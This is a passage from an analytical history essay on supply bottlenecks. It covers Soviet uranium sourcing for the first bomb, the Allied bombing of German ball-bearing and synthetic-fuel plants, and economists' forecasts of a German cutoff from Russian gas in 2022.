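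By July 1949 they had found another possible bottleneck, heavy water, which can slow the neutrons in a reactor. They had proof that the Soviets were making it, but not even a rumor that the Soviets were making or buying graphite pure enough to do the same job. Arneson wrote that if the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors, they could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951, and that the stock of heavy water was "the absolutely limiting factor". He added that a graphite reactor "cannot however be dismissed".

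The calcium could also have helped settle this question. Heavy-water reactors tolerate many more impurities than graphite ones, and the Soviets had ordered calcium pure enough for graphite. Lowenhaupt thinks his colleagues missed this because the United States had used the same very pure uranium in both kinds of reactor, and they assumed the Soviets would do the same. The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk in the Urals, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, so the shortage of heavy water did not delay the bomb.

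## How the Soviet Union obtained enough uranium

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the Soviet bomb project, asked for 200 tons of pure uranium metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for the first production reactor. Medvedev adds in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* that Kurchatov began with 700 grams of uranium powder left over from before the war. His request was close to what the reactors took. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) gives the load of the experimental reactor, F-1, as 46 tons and the first load of the production reactor as 150 tons.

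In May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide, containing about six tons of uranium. The two reactors needed more than thirty times as much. In 1943 the United States had supplied 10 kilograms of uranium metal and 300 kilograms of uranium oxide and nitrate under Lend-Lease, its wartime aid program. Groves had let the order through because a refusal would have hinted at the American project and because he hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory.

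### Uranium captured in Germany

The main Soviet search party reached Berlin on 3 May 1945, with several physicists dressed as colonels of the NKVD, the Soviet security service. At the Auergesellschaft works in Oranienburg, which the Americans had bombed heavily, Soviet searchers found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide.

Two of the physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, went looking for more uranium. Records at a factory in Berlin showed that a company named Rohes had shipped several hundred tons of it, but not where it had gone. They had the head of the firm's Belgian office arrested, and after a night with military counterintelligence he named a town called Neustadt. About ten towns in the Soviet zone had that name. They found the uranium in the last one they visited, in barrels in a tannery's warehouse, and sent more than 100 tons of uranium oxide to Moscow.

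Kurchatov reported in 1946 that the searchers had brought back 300 tons of oxide and other uranium compounds. Oleynikov thinks this agrees with the finds at Oranienburg and Neustadt, but the amounts he gives for the two places add up to only a little over 200 tons. A third find, in Vienna, was 340 kilograms of metal. Three hundred tons of oxide contain about 255 tons of uranium, about 59 tons more than the two reactors needed. If the true total was 200 tons, it contained only about 170 tons of uranium, which would have been 26 tons too little even before any losses in purification.

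According to Khariton, Kurchatov believed that the captured uranium had saved the project a year. This is one participant's report of another's opinion, and neither man explained how the project would have obtained uranium without it. The search disrupted the project for much less than a year. Close to 40 Soviet atomic scientists went to Germany when Kurchatov's laboratory had a staff of fewer than 100, and Oleynikov reckons that work in Moscow almost stopped for about two months.

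### Labor in the Saxon mines

American troops occupied large parts of Saxony and Thuringia in April 1945. Before they withdrew that summer, they took Germany's entire radium reserve of 21.8 grams but left the uranium ore in the ground. The economic historian Rainer Karlsch, whose article on the mines appeared in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* (Mahlert, Karlsch and colleagues, 1993), thinks the Americans knew of the deposits in broad outline but trusted in their technical lead. Zeman writes in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb* that in August 1945 nobody yet knew that Saxony had the richest uranium deposits in Europe. Both could be right, since the Americans may have known of the deposits without knowing their size.

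Soviet geologists began an intensive survey in September 1945, and miners brought up the first tons in April 1946. The Soviet authorities named the mining company Wismut, the German word for bismuth, and avoided mentioning uranium.

| Date | Registered workers | Uranium mined in the year | Uranium per registered worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1946 | 10,000 | 17.2 tons | 1.7 kg |
| December 1947 | 46,000 | 145 tons | 3.2 kg |
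| December 1948 | 100,000 | | |
| June 1949 | 137,000 | | |

The workforce figures come from Karlsch, and the 1946 output comes from the published history of Wismut. The 1947 output is less certain, as it comes from *Wismut region, Germany*, a page by antinuclear campaigners that describes the figure as a yield of uranium ore. The figure must refer to the uranium in the ore, because otherwise each worker would have mined only about three kilograms of ore in a year. The company's history gives no output for 1948 or 1949, and Karlsch writes that the Soviets removed the most important records from before 1956.

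Because the company was hiring throughout 1947, its average workforce that year was closer to 28,000, and output was about 5.2 kilograms of uranium per worker. At that rate, the production reactor's first load took about 29,000 worker-years of labor. The miners had few machines and sorted the ore by hand, separating rich pieces from waste rock, so more labor made up for poorer ore.

The company gives a peak of around 200,000 employees in 1950/51, far above any figure in Karlsch's records. His next counts are 110,000 in April 1950 and 133,000 in December 1953. The first covers only workers registered at the labor office in Aue, so it is not evidence that the workforce shrank after June 1949. Labor offices also missed some Soviet staff and some people the company hired directly. Large recruitment drives continued until late 1951, so the peak probably fell between his two dates. Turnover was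 also very high, so a count of everyone who worked there during a year would exceed a count on a single day. These differences could explain much of the gap, which concerns only the period after the first Soviet test. Karlsch rejects older estimates of 250,000 to 400,000.

At first the company could not attract nearly enough volunteers. The Soviet military government ordered labor offices to find tens of thousands of workers under an Allied order of January 1946, which let officials assign people to jobs for six months to two years. If someone refused, the clerk could write in his workbook that he was fit for mining but had declined to go. He then lost access to other jobs, higher rations and any unemployment benefit. Soviet intelligence officers arrested doctors who found too many recruits unfit. Conscripts could legally leave after six months, but the company often kept the identity papers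 they needed to get ration coupons. Some fled, and those the police caught returned in handcuffs.

High wages and extra food gradually replaced compulsion, and from 1949 the company hardly needed conscripts. According to reports from mid-1949, 30 percent of its workers did not have enough to do, which suggests that extra workers were adding little without more shafts and equipment.

Many of the miners lived in barracks and tents. The town of Johanngeorgenstadt had 6,559 inhabitants in 1946 and about 32,870 a few years later. Underground, ventilation was poor and there were no dust masks, although doctors had long known of a lung disease among the miners of nearby Schneeberg. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Historical Development* estimates the miners' exposure to radon decay products at 30 to 300 working level months a year in 1946–1955, compared with 1 to 4 in 1976–1989. The early figures are reconstructions,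 since the company began regular measurements in Saxony only in 1966, according to Germany's radiation protection office, BfS (2018). By the early 1990s former miners had reported 7,000 cases of lung cancer. Karlsch nevertheless rejects the comparisons with Stalin's labor camps that Western commentators often made at the time.

An American estimate that Karlsch considers fairly reliable puts the company's costs at 96 million marks in 1946, 413 million in 1947, 647 million in 1948 and 763 million in 1949. The 1947 cost was about 2,850 marks per kilogram of uranium. These figures exclude housing, compensation and cleaning up the land. The occupied zone paid most of the cost, which made it easier for the Soviet Union to accept such expensive uranium. For 1949, the Soviets credited 350 million marks to Germany's reparations account, less than half of that year's cost.

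### Jáchymov

The Red Army occupied the Jáchymov mines in Czechoslovakia in August 1945, and the Soviet and Czechoslovak governments signed a secret treaty on 23 November. It made the Soviet Union the only buyer of Czechoslovak uranium, at the cost of production plus a normal profit. A joint commission with two members from each side oversaw the mines, and the treaty required the technical director to be a Soviet appointee. Zeman suspects the negotiators may have modeled the treaty on the 1944 agreement that secured Belgium's uranium for Britain and the United States, since Soviet spies had reported on that agreement in detail.

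Czechoslovakia was expelling its German population, and the mines were short of workers. The Soviets therefore began sending German prisoners of war, who made up 3,563 of the 7,966 employees in 1948. The authorities also granted Czechoslovak citizenship to local Germans willing to mine uranium. Bártík and Šedivý date the prisoner-of-war camps to 1946–1950 and the first forced-labor camps for uranium to 1949.

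Medvedev puts the number of prisoners of war much higher, at almost 50,000 in the Czechoslovak and German mines combined in 1948. This figure is hard to reconcile with Zeman's count for Jáchymov and with Karlsch's account that civilian conscripts and volunteers did the work at Wismut.

Zeman does not give the mines' yearly output. If each employee produced as much as a Saxon miner did in 1947, Jáchymov would have supplied about 40 tons of uranium in 1948. This is only a rough guess, and the supply table below leaves Jáchymov out.

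### The poor ores of Central Asia

The Soviet government ordered the first uranium mine on its own territory in November 1942, at Taboshar in Tajikistan. Progress was very slow. At the end of 1944 the Soviet uranium industry employed 500 people, and donkeys carried the ore over mountain paths in loads of 75 to 100 kilograms. Stalin transferred the mines to the NKVD that December. In May 1945 he put the whole region under a single enterprise, Combine No. 6, which had 2,295 prisoners at work by August.

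According to Medvedev, the combine processed 10,000 tons of ore in 1945, 35,000 tons in 1946 and 176,000 tons in 1947. The 1947 ore yielded 66 tons of concentrate containing almost 25 tons of uranium metal, or about 140 grams per ton of ore. American high-grade ore held at least 500 kilograms per ton, so the Soviets had to dig and crush about 3,500 times as much rock for the same amount of metal. Even ore considered rich in Central Asia was only about 0.1 percent uranium, far below the 1 to 2 percent that Steury gives for much of the Soviet ore.

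Production of concentrate doubled in 1948, and by 1950 the combine was processing more than 600,000 tons of ore a year. It had 18,000 workers by then, 7,210 of them prisoners. Others were deported Crimean Tatars, and still others were Moldavians whom the authorities illegally kept from going home because they might reveal the mines' location. If each ton of ore yielded as much uranium in 1950 as in 1947, the combine's ore yielded about 85 tons of uranium that year, or 4.7 kilograms per worker, which is close to the Saxon figure for 1947.

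These mines took the longest to become useful. Five years after the order to begin, they were producing 25 tons a year, and at that rate they would have taken almost eight years to produce what the reactors needed.

### Vacuum pumps

The American export controls of April 1946 covered vacuum pumps and stopped an order from Amtorg, the Soviet trading organization in New York. The Bitterfeld works needed such pumps, and containers of heat-resistant steel, to distill calcium. In mid-1947 American intelligence officers learned that Bitterfeld was short of the steel and that a firm in the American zone of Germany was late delivering the pumps. The American command in Europe then stopped all shipments of both to the Soviet zone.

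Lowenhaupt thought it "problematical" how much the embargo slowed the Soviet program, if it slowed it at all. A rough calculation supports his doubt. Both reactors together needed 196 tons of uranium, which required 98 tons of calcium at the American analysts' yield of two tons of uranium per ton of calcium. The plant could produce that much calcium in a little over three months at the 30 tons a month the Soviets had ordered, or in less than seven months if missing pumps halved its output. Lowenhaupt was more certain that the embargo forced Soviet and Eastern European industry to widen its range of products quickly.

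### Supply against the reactors' needs

The following table adds up the uranium from each source, in tons of uranium content before processing losses. It counts all 300 tons of captured material as oxide. The total for the Soviet mines combines Kurchatov's stock of May 1945, an estimate of 5 tons for 1946 based on the amount of ore, and Medvedev's figures for the next two years.

| End of year | Captured | Saxony | Soviet mines | Total | Needed for reactor loads |
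|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 255 | 0 | 6 | 261 | 0 |
| 1946 | 255 | 17 | 11 | 283 | 46 |
| 1947 | 255 | 162 | 36 | 453 | 46 |
| 1948 | 255 | 162 plus 1948 output | 86 | 503 plus Saxony's 1948 output | 196 |

By the end of 1945 the Soviets had enough uranium for both reactors, before allowing for losses in making pure metal and the time new ore took to pass through the mills and furnaces. The works cited here don't give the losses for these years, so the next table gives a range for each delay. The lower figure is the delay if the Soviets lost nothing and could use the uranium at once, and the higher figure is the delay if they lost half of it and needed six months to get the rest into a reactor. Both assume that Saxony still produced 145 tons in 1948, which is probably too low given how fast the workforce was growing, and that the Soviet mines produced 50 tons in 1949 and 85 tons a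 year from 1950.

| Source removed | Delay to F-1, which started in December 1946 | Delay to the production reactor, loaded around mid-1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Captured uranium | 1.5 to 11 months | 0 to 12 months |
| Saxony | none | 0 to 24 months |
| Soviet mines | none | none |
| Captured uranium and Saxony | 15 to 32 months | 26 to 60 months |

Kurchatov's estimate of a year's saving could thus be right, but only if losses were heavy and processing was slow. It also depends on whether the project could have built the production reactor without first learning from F-1. If it could not, a late F-1 would have delayed everything after it.

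Saxony has the widest range because the captured uranium was just enough for both reactors if little was lost. If losses were heavy, the Soviets could not have filled the production reactor in 1948 without Saxon ore. Wismut says the first bomb used uranium from its mines. Medvedev attributes most of the reactor's uranium to the captured stock and the German and Czechoslovak mines together, but does not give a separate share for each.

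Any one source could largely make up for the loss of another, so losing both German sources would have delayed the bomb far more than the two separate delays suggest. The Soviet Union tested its bomb about 14 months after loading the reactor. With the same interval, it would have tested one between late 1951 and the second half of 1954 if it had had only its own mines. The CIA's forecast of mid-1953 falls within that range, so it would have been sensible for a country without Saxony, Jáchymov or captured German oxide.

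Even these delays may be too long, because the calculation ignores that if one source disappeared, the others could have produced more. Without Saxony, Moscow would surely have sent more prisoners to mine in Central Asia and demanded more ore from Jáchymov. New mines would still have taken years to open, so this would have helped less in 1947 than in 1951.

### How much the shortage slowed the program

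Historians of the Soviet project think the West was right that uranium was scarce. Oleynikov calls the Soviet Union "catastrophically short" of it and says the program may have been impossible without the captured stock. Medvedev writes that even the doubled output of the Soviet mines in 1948 was not enough for the production reactor.

The shortage also influenced the choice of bomb. According to Medvedev, Kurchatov built a plutonium bomb first partly because it seemed to make better use of scarce uranium. A uranium bomb needs the isotope uranium-235, which makes up only 0.71 percent of natural uranium, and use in a reactor lowers that share only to 0.69 percent. After chemists had removed the plutonium, the plant that separated uranium-235 could therefore use the same uranium again. The recycled uranium was more radioactive and more dangerous for the plant's workers to handle.

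The case that a uranium shortage delayed the Soviets is clearest for the period before May 1945. By then, two and a half years after deciding to mine uranium, they had only an eighth of what the F-1 reactor would need. Buying rich Congolese ore in 1943 would have removed that obstacle. But the project was also very small. It made its first kilogram of uranium metal in the autumn of 1944, and Oleynikov describes it as relatively dormant until the bombing of Hiroshima. The supply figures do not separate the time lost to scarce ore from the time lost to a war that left few people and little money for physics.

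The case that a lack of ore held up the Soviet program is weaker from the summer of 1945. The captured stock contained more than five times the uranium that the F-1 reactor needed, yet F-1 did not start for another year and a half. That summer, Nikolaus Riehl's German team was still touring the country looking for a site for a uranium factory. Purifying the uranium and turning it into metal probably delayed F-1 more than the ore supply did.

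The Soviets began building the production reactor's site near Kyshtym, in the Urals, long before they had enough uranium to fill the reactor. Stalin signed the order in March 1946, the first 10,000 prisoners arrived that July, and by 1948 the workforce had reached 45,000 prisoners, soldiers and other builders. Since mining and construction went on at the same time, a uranium shortage could delay the bomb only by the months that a finished reactor stood waiting for fuel. If all the sources in the table are counted, the uranium would have been ready by about February 1948 even under the unfavorable assumptions. The reactor may have waited some months if losses were worse than half, but it could not have waited several years, because the Soviets loaded it that spring and summer.

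The shortage lasted much longer for the arsenal. At the start of 1953, almost half of the uranium going into the newer Soviet reactors still came from Czechoslovakia and East Germany.

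## Bombing German ball bearings and German fuel, 1943–1945

German industry had only weeks or months to replace what Allied bombers destroyed, while the Soviet Union had about four years to make up for its lack of rich ore. Between 1943 and 1945, the American and British air forces attacked Germany's supplies of ball bearings and synthetic fuel, which every German weapon seemed to depend on. Arms output reached new records after the attacks on bearings, but the loss of fuel grounded aircraft and stranded tanks.

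The main early account of both campaigns is the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945). The Secretary of War set up the Survey in November 1944. Its staff inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas, collected company and government records, and questioned nearly all the surviving leaders.

### Why planners chose Schweinfurt

Ball bearings use a ring of steel balls to let a shaft turn with little friction. Aircraft engines, tanks and machine tools contain them. In mid-1943, plants in and around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's ball bearings.

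The British and American chiefs of staff approved a plan for a Combined Bomber Offensive on 18 May 1943, and a directive of 10 June put it into effect, according to ibiblio's *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. The plan gave first priority to the German aircraft industry and made bearings a complementary target. It assumed that arms production required bearings in fixed proportion to output. Since a few factories made half of the bearings, a few successful raids should stop a large part of arms production. The Survey later agreed that an adequate supply of bearings was indispensable.

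On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt and severely damaged its ball bearing plants. The town's output in September was 35 percent of its level before the raid, so Germany had lost about a third of its bearing production. On 14 October, 228 American bombers severely damaged the plants again. Even if the second raid had stopped Schweinfurt's production completely, about half of Germany's would have remained.

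The Americans lost 36 bombers in the first raid and 62 in the second, which also left another 138 damaged. The bombers had flown beyond the range of their fighter escorts. The Americans could not sustain such losses, so they suspended unescorted deep raids and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

### How German industry managed with fewer bearings

German manufacturers had substantial stocks of bearings when the raids began. A stock equal to one month's normal output can make up for losing a third of production for three months, so even modest stocks gave the industry time to adjust.

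Designers also replaced ball bearings with other types wherever they could. One alternative was the plain bearing, in which the shaft turns inside a smooth sleeve without balls or rollers. According to Harrison, Olson thought that a large share of Germany's ball bearings had been going into equipment that could have used plain ones. Once manufacturers changed those designs, they could keep the remaining ball bearings for the much smaller range of uses that required them.

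Meanwhile the government appointed a commissioner with unlimited priority for workers and materials, who rebuilt the industry and dispersed it to other sites. Bombs had damaged the factory buildings far more than the machines inside, which the Survey found to be fairly common in such raids. Workers could therefore repair the surviving machines or move them elsewhere. Despite further attacks, bearing production was back to its old level by the autumn of 1944.

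Germany also imported bearings from Sweden and Switzerland. Sweden had supplied roughly a tenth of German needs up to 1943, so imports at that rate could not have replaced a third of German output. The Survey's summary does not list imports among the reasons for the recovery.

Some factories came close to running out of bearings. General Haywood Hansell, who had commanded an American bomber wing in England, called the episode "a close call for the Germans". In his account, published by ibiblio, individual factories sent motorcycle messengers to Schweinfurt to bring back bearings in dispatch cases. A company does that only when its stock is nearly gone, but it also means a small bag of bearings could keep a production line running.

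### Arms output after the raids

The Survey found "no evidence" that the bearing raids had any measurable effect on essential war production. John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist who directed its work on the overall effects of bombing, later called the attacks "sadly useless" in an article for Outlook India.

The production figures are a little less clear than that. *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* (Harrison, 2020) uses an index of finished German armaments, set at 100 in early 1942. The index had passed 230 by mid-1943 and stayed at that level until early 1944, a period that includes both Schweinfurt raids and the months of shortage. By summer 1944 it was above 300.

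If each weapon had needed a fixed number of bearings and factories had held no stocks, losing a third of the bearings would have cut the index from 230 to about 155. The index did not fall anywhere near that much. But without the raids it might have kept rising in late 1943, and a shortage that only slowed growth would be hard to detect.

Historians have other explanations for the pause. Harrison attributes much of it to aircraft, because bombing had destroyed Germany's main aluminum processing plant and aircraft firms were dispersing their factories. The economic historian Adam Tooze blames the British attacks on the Ruhr. Deliveries of Germany's two standard single-engine fighters fell from 1,050 in July 1943 to 560 in December, which the Survey attributes to raids on the aircraft plants themselves, the dispersal that followed, and bad weather for acceptance flights. Isolating the effect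 of bearings would require a model of the whole German war economy, and Harrison notes that nobody has built one.

The raids on ball-bearing plants cannot have had a large effect for long. The German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, when the bearing industry was still recovering, up from 15,596 in 1942.

### The attack on synthetic fuel

Germany had little crude oil. Before the war it had built an industry to make fuel from coal, mainly by hydrogenation, in which coal reacts with hydrogen under high pressure. Thirteen synthetic plants made nearly all of its aviation gasoline, and three more that opened in 1944 made the rest. *German Oil Production*, a postwar technical report, used figures from a director of the Leuna works to show that hydrogenation plants supplied the great majority of this gasoline.

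American bombers first attacked these plants on 12 May 1944 and returned on 28 May. The main campaign began after the Normandy landings in June, and by July the Allies had hit every major plant. The table gives the Survey's figures for the synthetic plants and wartime Allied estimates, reproduced by History Commons, of all the gasoline made in Axis Europe, both in tons a month.

| Month | Aviation gasoline, synthetic plants | All fuels, synthetic plants | All gasoline in Axis Europe (Allied estimate) |
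|---|---|---|---|
| April 1944 | 175,000 | over 300,000 | 530,000 |
| June 1944 | | 107,000 | |
| July 1944 | 30,000 | | |
| September 1944 | 5,000 | 17,000 | |
| October 1944 | | | 160,000 |
| November 1944 | | | 170,000 |
| December 1944 | | | 150,000 |
| January 1945 | | | 105,000 |

Aviation gasoline production fell by 83 percent between April and July and by 97 percent between April and September. It recovered somewhat in November and December but never came near its old level. Panzerworld's *Yearly Production and Consumption*, which draws on another of the Survey's reports, gives a total of 1,105,000 tons for 1944. If the plants made 160,000 to 175,000 tons a month from January to April, they averaged 50,000 to 60,000 tons a month for the rest of the year.

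The armed forces felt the shortage gradually. By December, according to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, it had become catastrophic. The German army opened its Ardennes offensive that month without enough fuel and counted on capturing Allied stocks. It failed to capture them, and many tank units ran out of fuel and were lost. In February and March 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks against the Soviet bridgehead at Baranov on the Vistula, but the tanks had no gasoline to move, so Soviet troops overran them. The Ardennes offensive came about seven months after the first raid, and the defeat at Baranov nine or ten months after it.

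### Why Germany could not replace the fuel

According to Panzerworld, Germany had 440,000 tons of aviation fuel in reserve at the end of 1943, almost three months' consumption at that year's rate. This would have been ample if Germany had lost only a third of its fuel production, as it did with bearings in September 1943. When fuel production fell by more than 80 percent, the reserve lasted about half a year. The stock had fallen to 146,000 tons by the end of 1944, although the air force had cut its annual consumption by 23 percent.

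Other suppliers could not fill the gap. Romania and Hungary supplied about a quarter of Germany's liquid fuels in 1943. Bombing and the mining of the Danube cut Romanian deliveries in 1944, and the Soviet army occupied Romania that August.

The synthetic fuel plants were also much harder to disperse than bearing factories, because a hydrogenation plant is one large complex whose parts depend on each other, while a firm can move lathes and grinding machines into small workshops. The government again appointed a commissioner, Edmund Geilenberg, and gave him overriding priority and as many as 350,000 workers to repair, disperse and bury the industry. His dispersed and underground plants were still incomplete when the war ended.

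His repair crews were much more successful, so the bombers had to keep returning. At Leuna, the largest plant, the crews repeatedly restored production within days:

| Attack in 1944 | What happened next |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Partial operation after about 10 days |
| 28 May | Partial production on 3 June, 75 percent of capacity in early July |
| 7 July | Restart after 2 days, 53 percent by 19 July |
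| 20 July | Restart after 3 days, 35 percent by 27 July |
| 28 and 29 July | Shutdown, prolonged by five more attacks from 24 August to 7 October |
| 2 November (small raid) | 28 percent by 20 November |

Six more heavy attacks in November and December, mostly in bad weather, had little effect, yet the plant reached only 15 percent of capacity in January. Its output averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war.

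Redesigning equipment had reduced the need for bearings, but an aircraft engine burns a fairly fixed amount of fuel per hour of flight, and no redesign could change that quickly. The German air force could save fuel only by running its engines less. In August 1944 it cut the final running-in of new engines from two hours to half an hour and reduced pilot training further. These measures saved fuel at once, but presumably made engines less reliable and pilots less capable.

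German factories meanwhile kept producing aircraft. The air force accepted a record 3,375 fighters in September 1944, but the synthetic plants made only about one and a half tons of aviation gasoline per fighter that month. Only a minority of these fighters appeared in combat. The Survey could not establish what happened to the rest, and suggested that the Germans might have lost them in transit or on airfields, grounded them for lack of gasoline or pilots, or exaggerated the production figures. By January 1945 the gasoline shortage had led Germany to stop making almost every type except jets, which could burn lower-grade fuel. A German witness quoted in EUCMH's *The Effects of Allied Bombing of Germany* (2022) said that shortages of fuel, ball bearings and some metal parts had held up the development of jets too.

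The British counterpart of the American Survey disputed how much of the fuel crisis was due to the raids on the plants. According to Harrison's summary, it held that bombing the railways did more to cause the final collapse, because it cut the plants off from their supplies and kept existing stocks from reaching the troops. Mierzejewski (2017), in *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945*, likewise traces the wider economic collapse to the broken link between coal and transport. The railway bombing may well explain why units ran out of fuel while 146,000 tons of aviation fuel were still in stock, but it does not explain how the shortage began. Rail shipments started to fall steeply only in August 1944, when output of aviation gasoline had already dropped by more than 80 percent.

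### Olson's argument and the fuel case

In a 1962 article on how planners chose targets for the Combined Bomber Offensive, Olson criticized them for confusing essential products with irreplaceable ones. The planners had asked which products the German war economy could not do without, and bearings were a reasonable answer. Germany did need bearings, but it could manage for months on much lower production.

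The loss of fuel did cripple the German armed forces, and Olson used it to show where substitution stops. Supplies had been tight throughout the war, so commanders had already given up many of the less important uses. By September 1944 the plants were making only 3 percent as much aviation gasoline as in April, too little for the essential uses.

Harrison points out that Germany's synthetic fuel industry was already a substitute, built before the war because Germany expected a blockade to cut off imported oil. So by the time bombers attacked it in 1944, Germany had used up its best way around an oil shortage. An analyst who looks only at the share of supply at risk would miss this. Losing half the supply of a product causes far more trouble when its users have already made the easy changes.

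The raids on the fuel plants also caused a shortage of nitrogen, which went through both stages within a few months. Germany needed nitrogen for explosives and fertilizer, and most of it came from the synthetic fuel plants. Monthly output fell from about 75,000 tons in early 1944 to about 20,000 at the end of the year. Farmers were allotted 54 percent of the supply in 1943–44. The government planned to cut their share to 25 percent for the following year, then gave them nothing, so ammunition makers at first received as much as before.

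But the 73 percent loss of nitrogen output exceeded the farms' share. Other uses had taken about 34,500 tons a month, and by December the plants were making less than that. The supply of explosives then declined, and munitions workers stretched it by filling shells partly with rock salt. A forecaster who assumed fixed proportions would have expected an ammunition shortage as soon as nitrogen output fell, and one who assumed easy substitution would have expected none. The farms' share of nitrogen was a good indication of how far output could fall before the supply of ammunition suffered.

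Rubber shows that even a deep cut in supply takes time to matter. By the end of 1944, damage to the fuel plants had reduced synthetic rubber production to about a sixth of its wartime peak. The Survey thought the shortage would have become critical if the war had continued, but found no sign that it had limited arms production or the army's movements before the war ended.

### Whether the bearing raids were a fair test

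Defenders of the bearing campaign reply that the Allies stopped too soon to learn whether it could work. Speer gave them some support in written answers to Allied questioners in July 1945, reproduced in EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022). He said that attacks on the chemical industry, which included the fuel plants, would have been enough to leave Germany defenseless, and he named ball bearings and power stations as "further targets of the same kind". A week after the first oil raid, he had warned Hitler that fuel production would soon be negligible "if they persist at it this time", according to a passage from his memoirs in Histclo's *World War II*. The words "this time" suggest that he remembered earlier campaigns the Allies had broken off.

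Speer was a prisoner in July 1945, and Harrison questions the factual basis and motives of another claim Speer made under interrogation, that German arms output in 1944 would have been 30 to 40 percent higher without bombing. But comparing Schweinfurt with Leuna supports Speer's view of the value of repeated attacks. WW2DB's *Schweinfurt Ball Bearing Factories* counts 22 raids on Schweinfurt over the whole war, and the Survey counts the same number on Leuna.

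| | Schweinfurt | Leuna |
|---|---|---|
| First raid | 17 August 1943 | 12 May 1944 |
| Number of raids | 22 | 22 |
| Bombs dropped | 7,933 tons | 18,328 tons |
| Pause after the second raid | about 4 months | 40 days |

Leuna was back at 75 percent of capacity about five weeks after its second raid. If the Allies had then left it alone for four months, as they did Schweinfurt, it would probably have returned to nearly full production. Much of the difference in results between the two campaigns came from how soon the bombers returned and how many bombs they carried, since the fuel plants were not especially slow to repair.

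Continued bombing would probably have hurt the bearing industry too, though perhaps not as badly. Raids on Schweinfurt alone could not have removed more than about half of national output. To cut more, the Allies would have had to find and bomb the other plants, including the new dispersed ones, while German designers kept removing ball bearings from equipment that did not need them. But the easiest design changes came first, and the messengers with their dispatch cases suggest that some factories had little slack left by the end of 1943. The evidence does not settle whether a longer campaign would have stopped arms production or only slowed it.

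Repeated raids on the ball bearing plants at Schweinfurt would have meant very heavy bomber losses in 1943. The Americans lost 27 percent of their bombers there in a single day that October, and four raids at that rate, without replacements, would have left them with less than a third of the force. The Allies could return to the fuel plant at Leuna in 1944 because they had gained control of the air by then. The long-range P-51 escort fighter became available in December 1943, and from early 1944 American escorts had orders to seek out German fighters instead of staying close to the bombers. By the spring the German air force could no longer oppose the raids effectively. Even then, the Allies flew 6,552 bomber sorties against Leuna alone, and Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production* counts 651 attacks on all oil targets, with more than 208,000 tons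 of bombs. The whole campaign against bearings used about 12,000 tons.

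## Germany without Russian gas, 2022

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany bought about 55 percent of its natural gas from Russia and had no terminal for importing gas by ship. After the invasion, some Germans expected industry to collapse if the Russian gas stopped, while others expected firms and households to find ways around the shortage. Both sides published numerical forecasts before the gas stopped that summer, so these can be compared with the outcome.

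The most detailed comparison is *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023). Moll and Schularick had helped write the best-known optimistic forecast, so they were judging their own work. The journal also printed comments by two outside economists, James Hamilton and Tarek Hassan, who largely agreed with the paper.

### The forecasts of spring 2022

Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television on 27 March that it was "irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models of a gas cutoff. He added that everyone he knew in business was sure a cutoff would shut down entire branches of industry. Four days later Martin Brudermüller, chief executive of the chemical company BASF, warned that a cutoff could cause Germany's worst economic crisis since the Second World War. Michael Hüther, who heads an industry-funded research institute, expected it to add two and a half to three million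 people to the unemployed.

Much of the alarm was about supply chains. Glassworks could not make bottles without gas, drug companies could not sell medicine without bottles, and hospitals could not treat patients without medicine. If each step needs a fixed amount of the product before it, a 20 percent cut in gas eventually reduces all industrial production by 20 percent.

Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), in *What if?*, had already reached a very different conclusion on 7 March, after ten days' work. They put the short-run loss of GDP at 0.5 to 3 percent, though Moll and colleagues later gave the range as 1 to 3 percent. Bachmann and colleagues' model covered 40 countries and the rest of the world, each with 30 sectors, and used trade data to show what each sector bought from every other. Firms in the model could partly replace one input with another and could import goods that take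 a lot of gas to make. The largest simulated loss was 2.3 percent, which the economists rounded up to 3 because the model left out the way falling consumer spending destroys jobs, which reduces spending further.

They also made a simpler calculation with the elasticity formula, treating gas as one input and everything else as the other. Gas made up about 1 percent of national spending, and they used a σ of 0.1, which is very close to fixed proportions. The table shows the results for other values of σ. Moll and colleagues report the losses from a 20 percent cut at σ = 0, 0.05 and 1, and the other figures in the table come from the same formula.

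| σ | Loss of output if gas falls 20% | Loss of output if gas falls 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.02 | 12.1% | 23.1% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Moll and colleagues emphasize how much the loss shrinks between σ = 0 and σ = 0.05, but this holds for a 20 percent cut in gas. With a 30 percent cut, the loss at σ = 0.05 is still 11.3 percent, close to the most pessimistic forecasts of the time. The optimistic forecast therefore depended on either a σ nearer to 0.1 or enough replacement gas to keep the cut small.

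Early data supported a value near 0.1. By mid-2022 German households had reduced their gas use by about 6 percent after price increases of 50 to 140 percent, which implies an elasticity between 0.07 and 0.15. (This is the response of gas use to its price, which is almost the same as σ when gas is a small part of total cost.)

Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12.7 percent, using assumptions that Moll and colleagues call extreme. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, predicted 5.1 percent. Jörg Kukies, who ran the economics division of Scholz's office, concluded in May that nobody could tell whether the loss would be 2 percent or 10, and the government kept importing Russian gas.

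### How Germany replaced the gas

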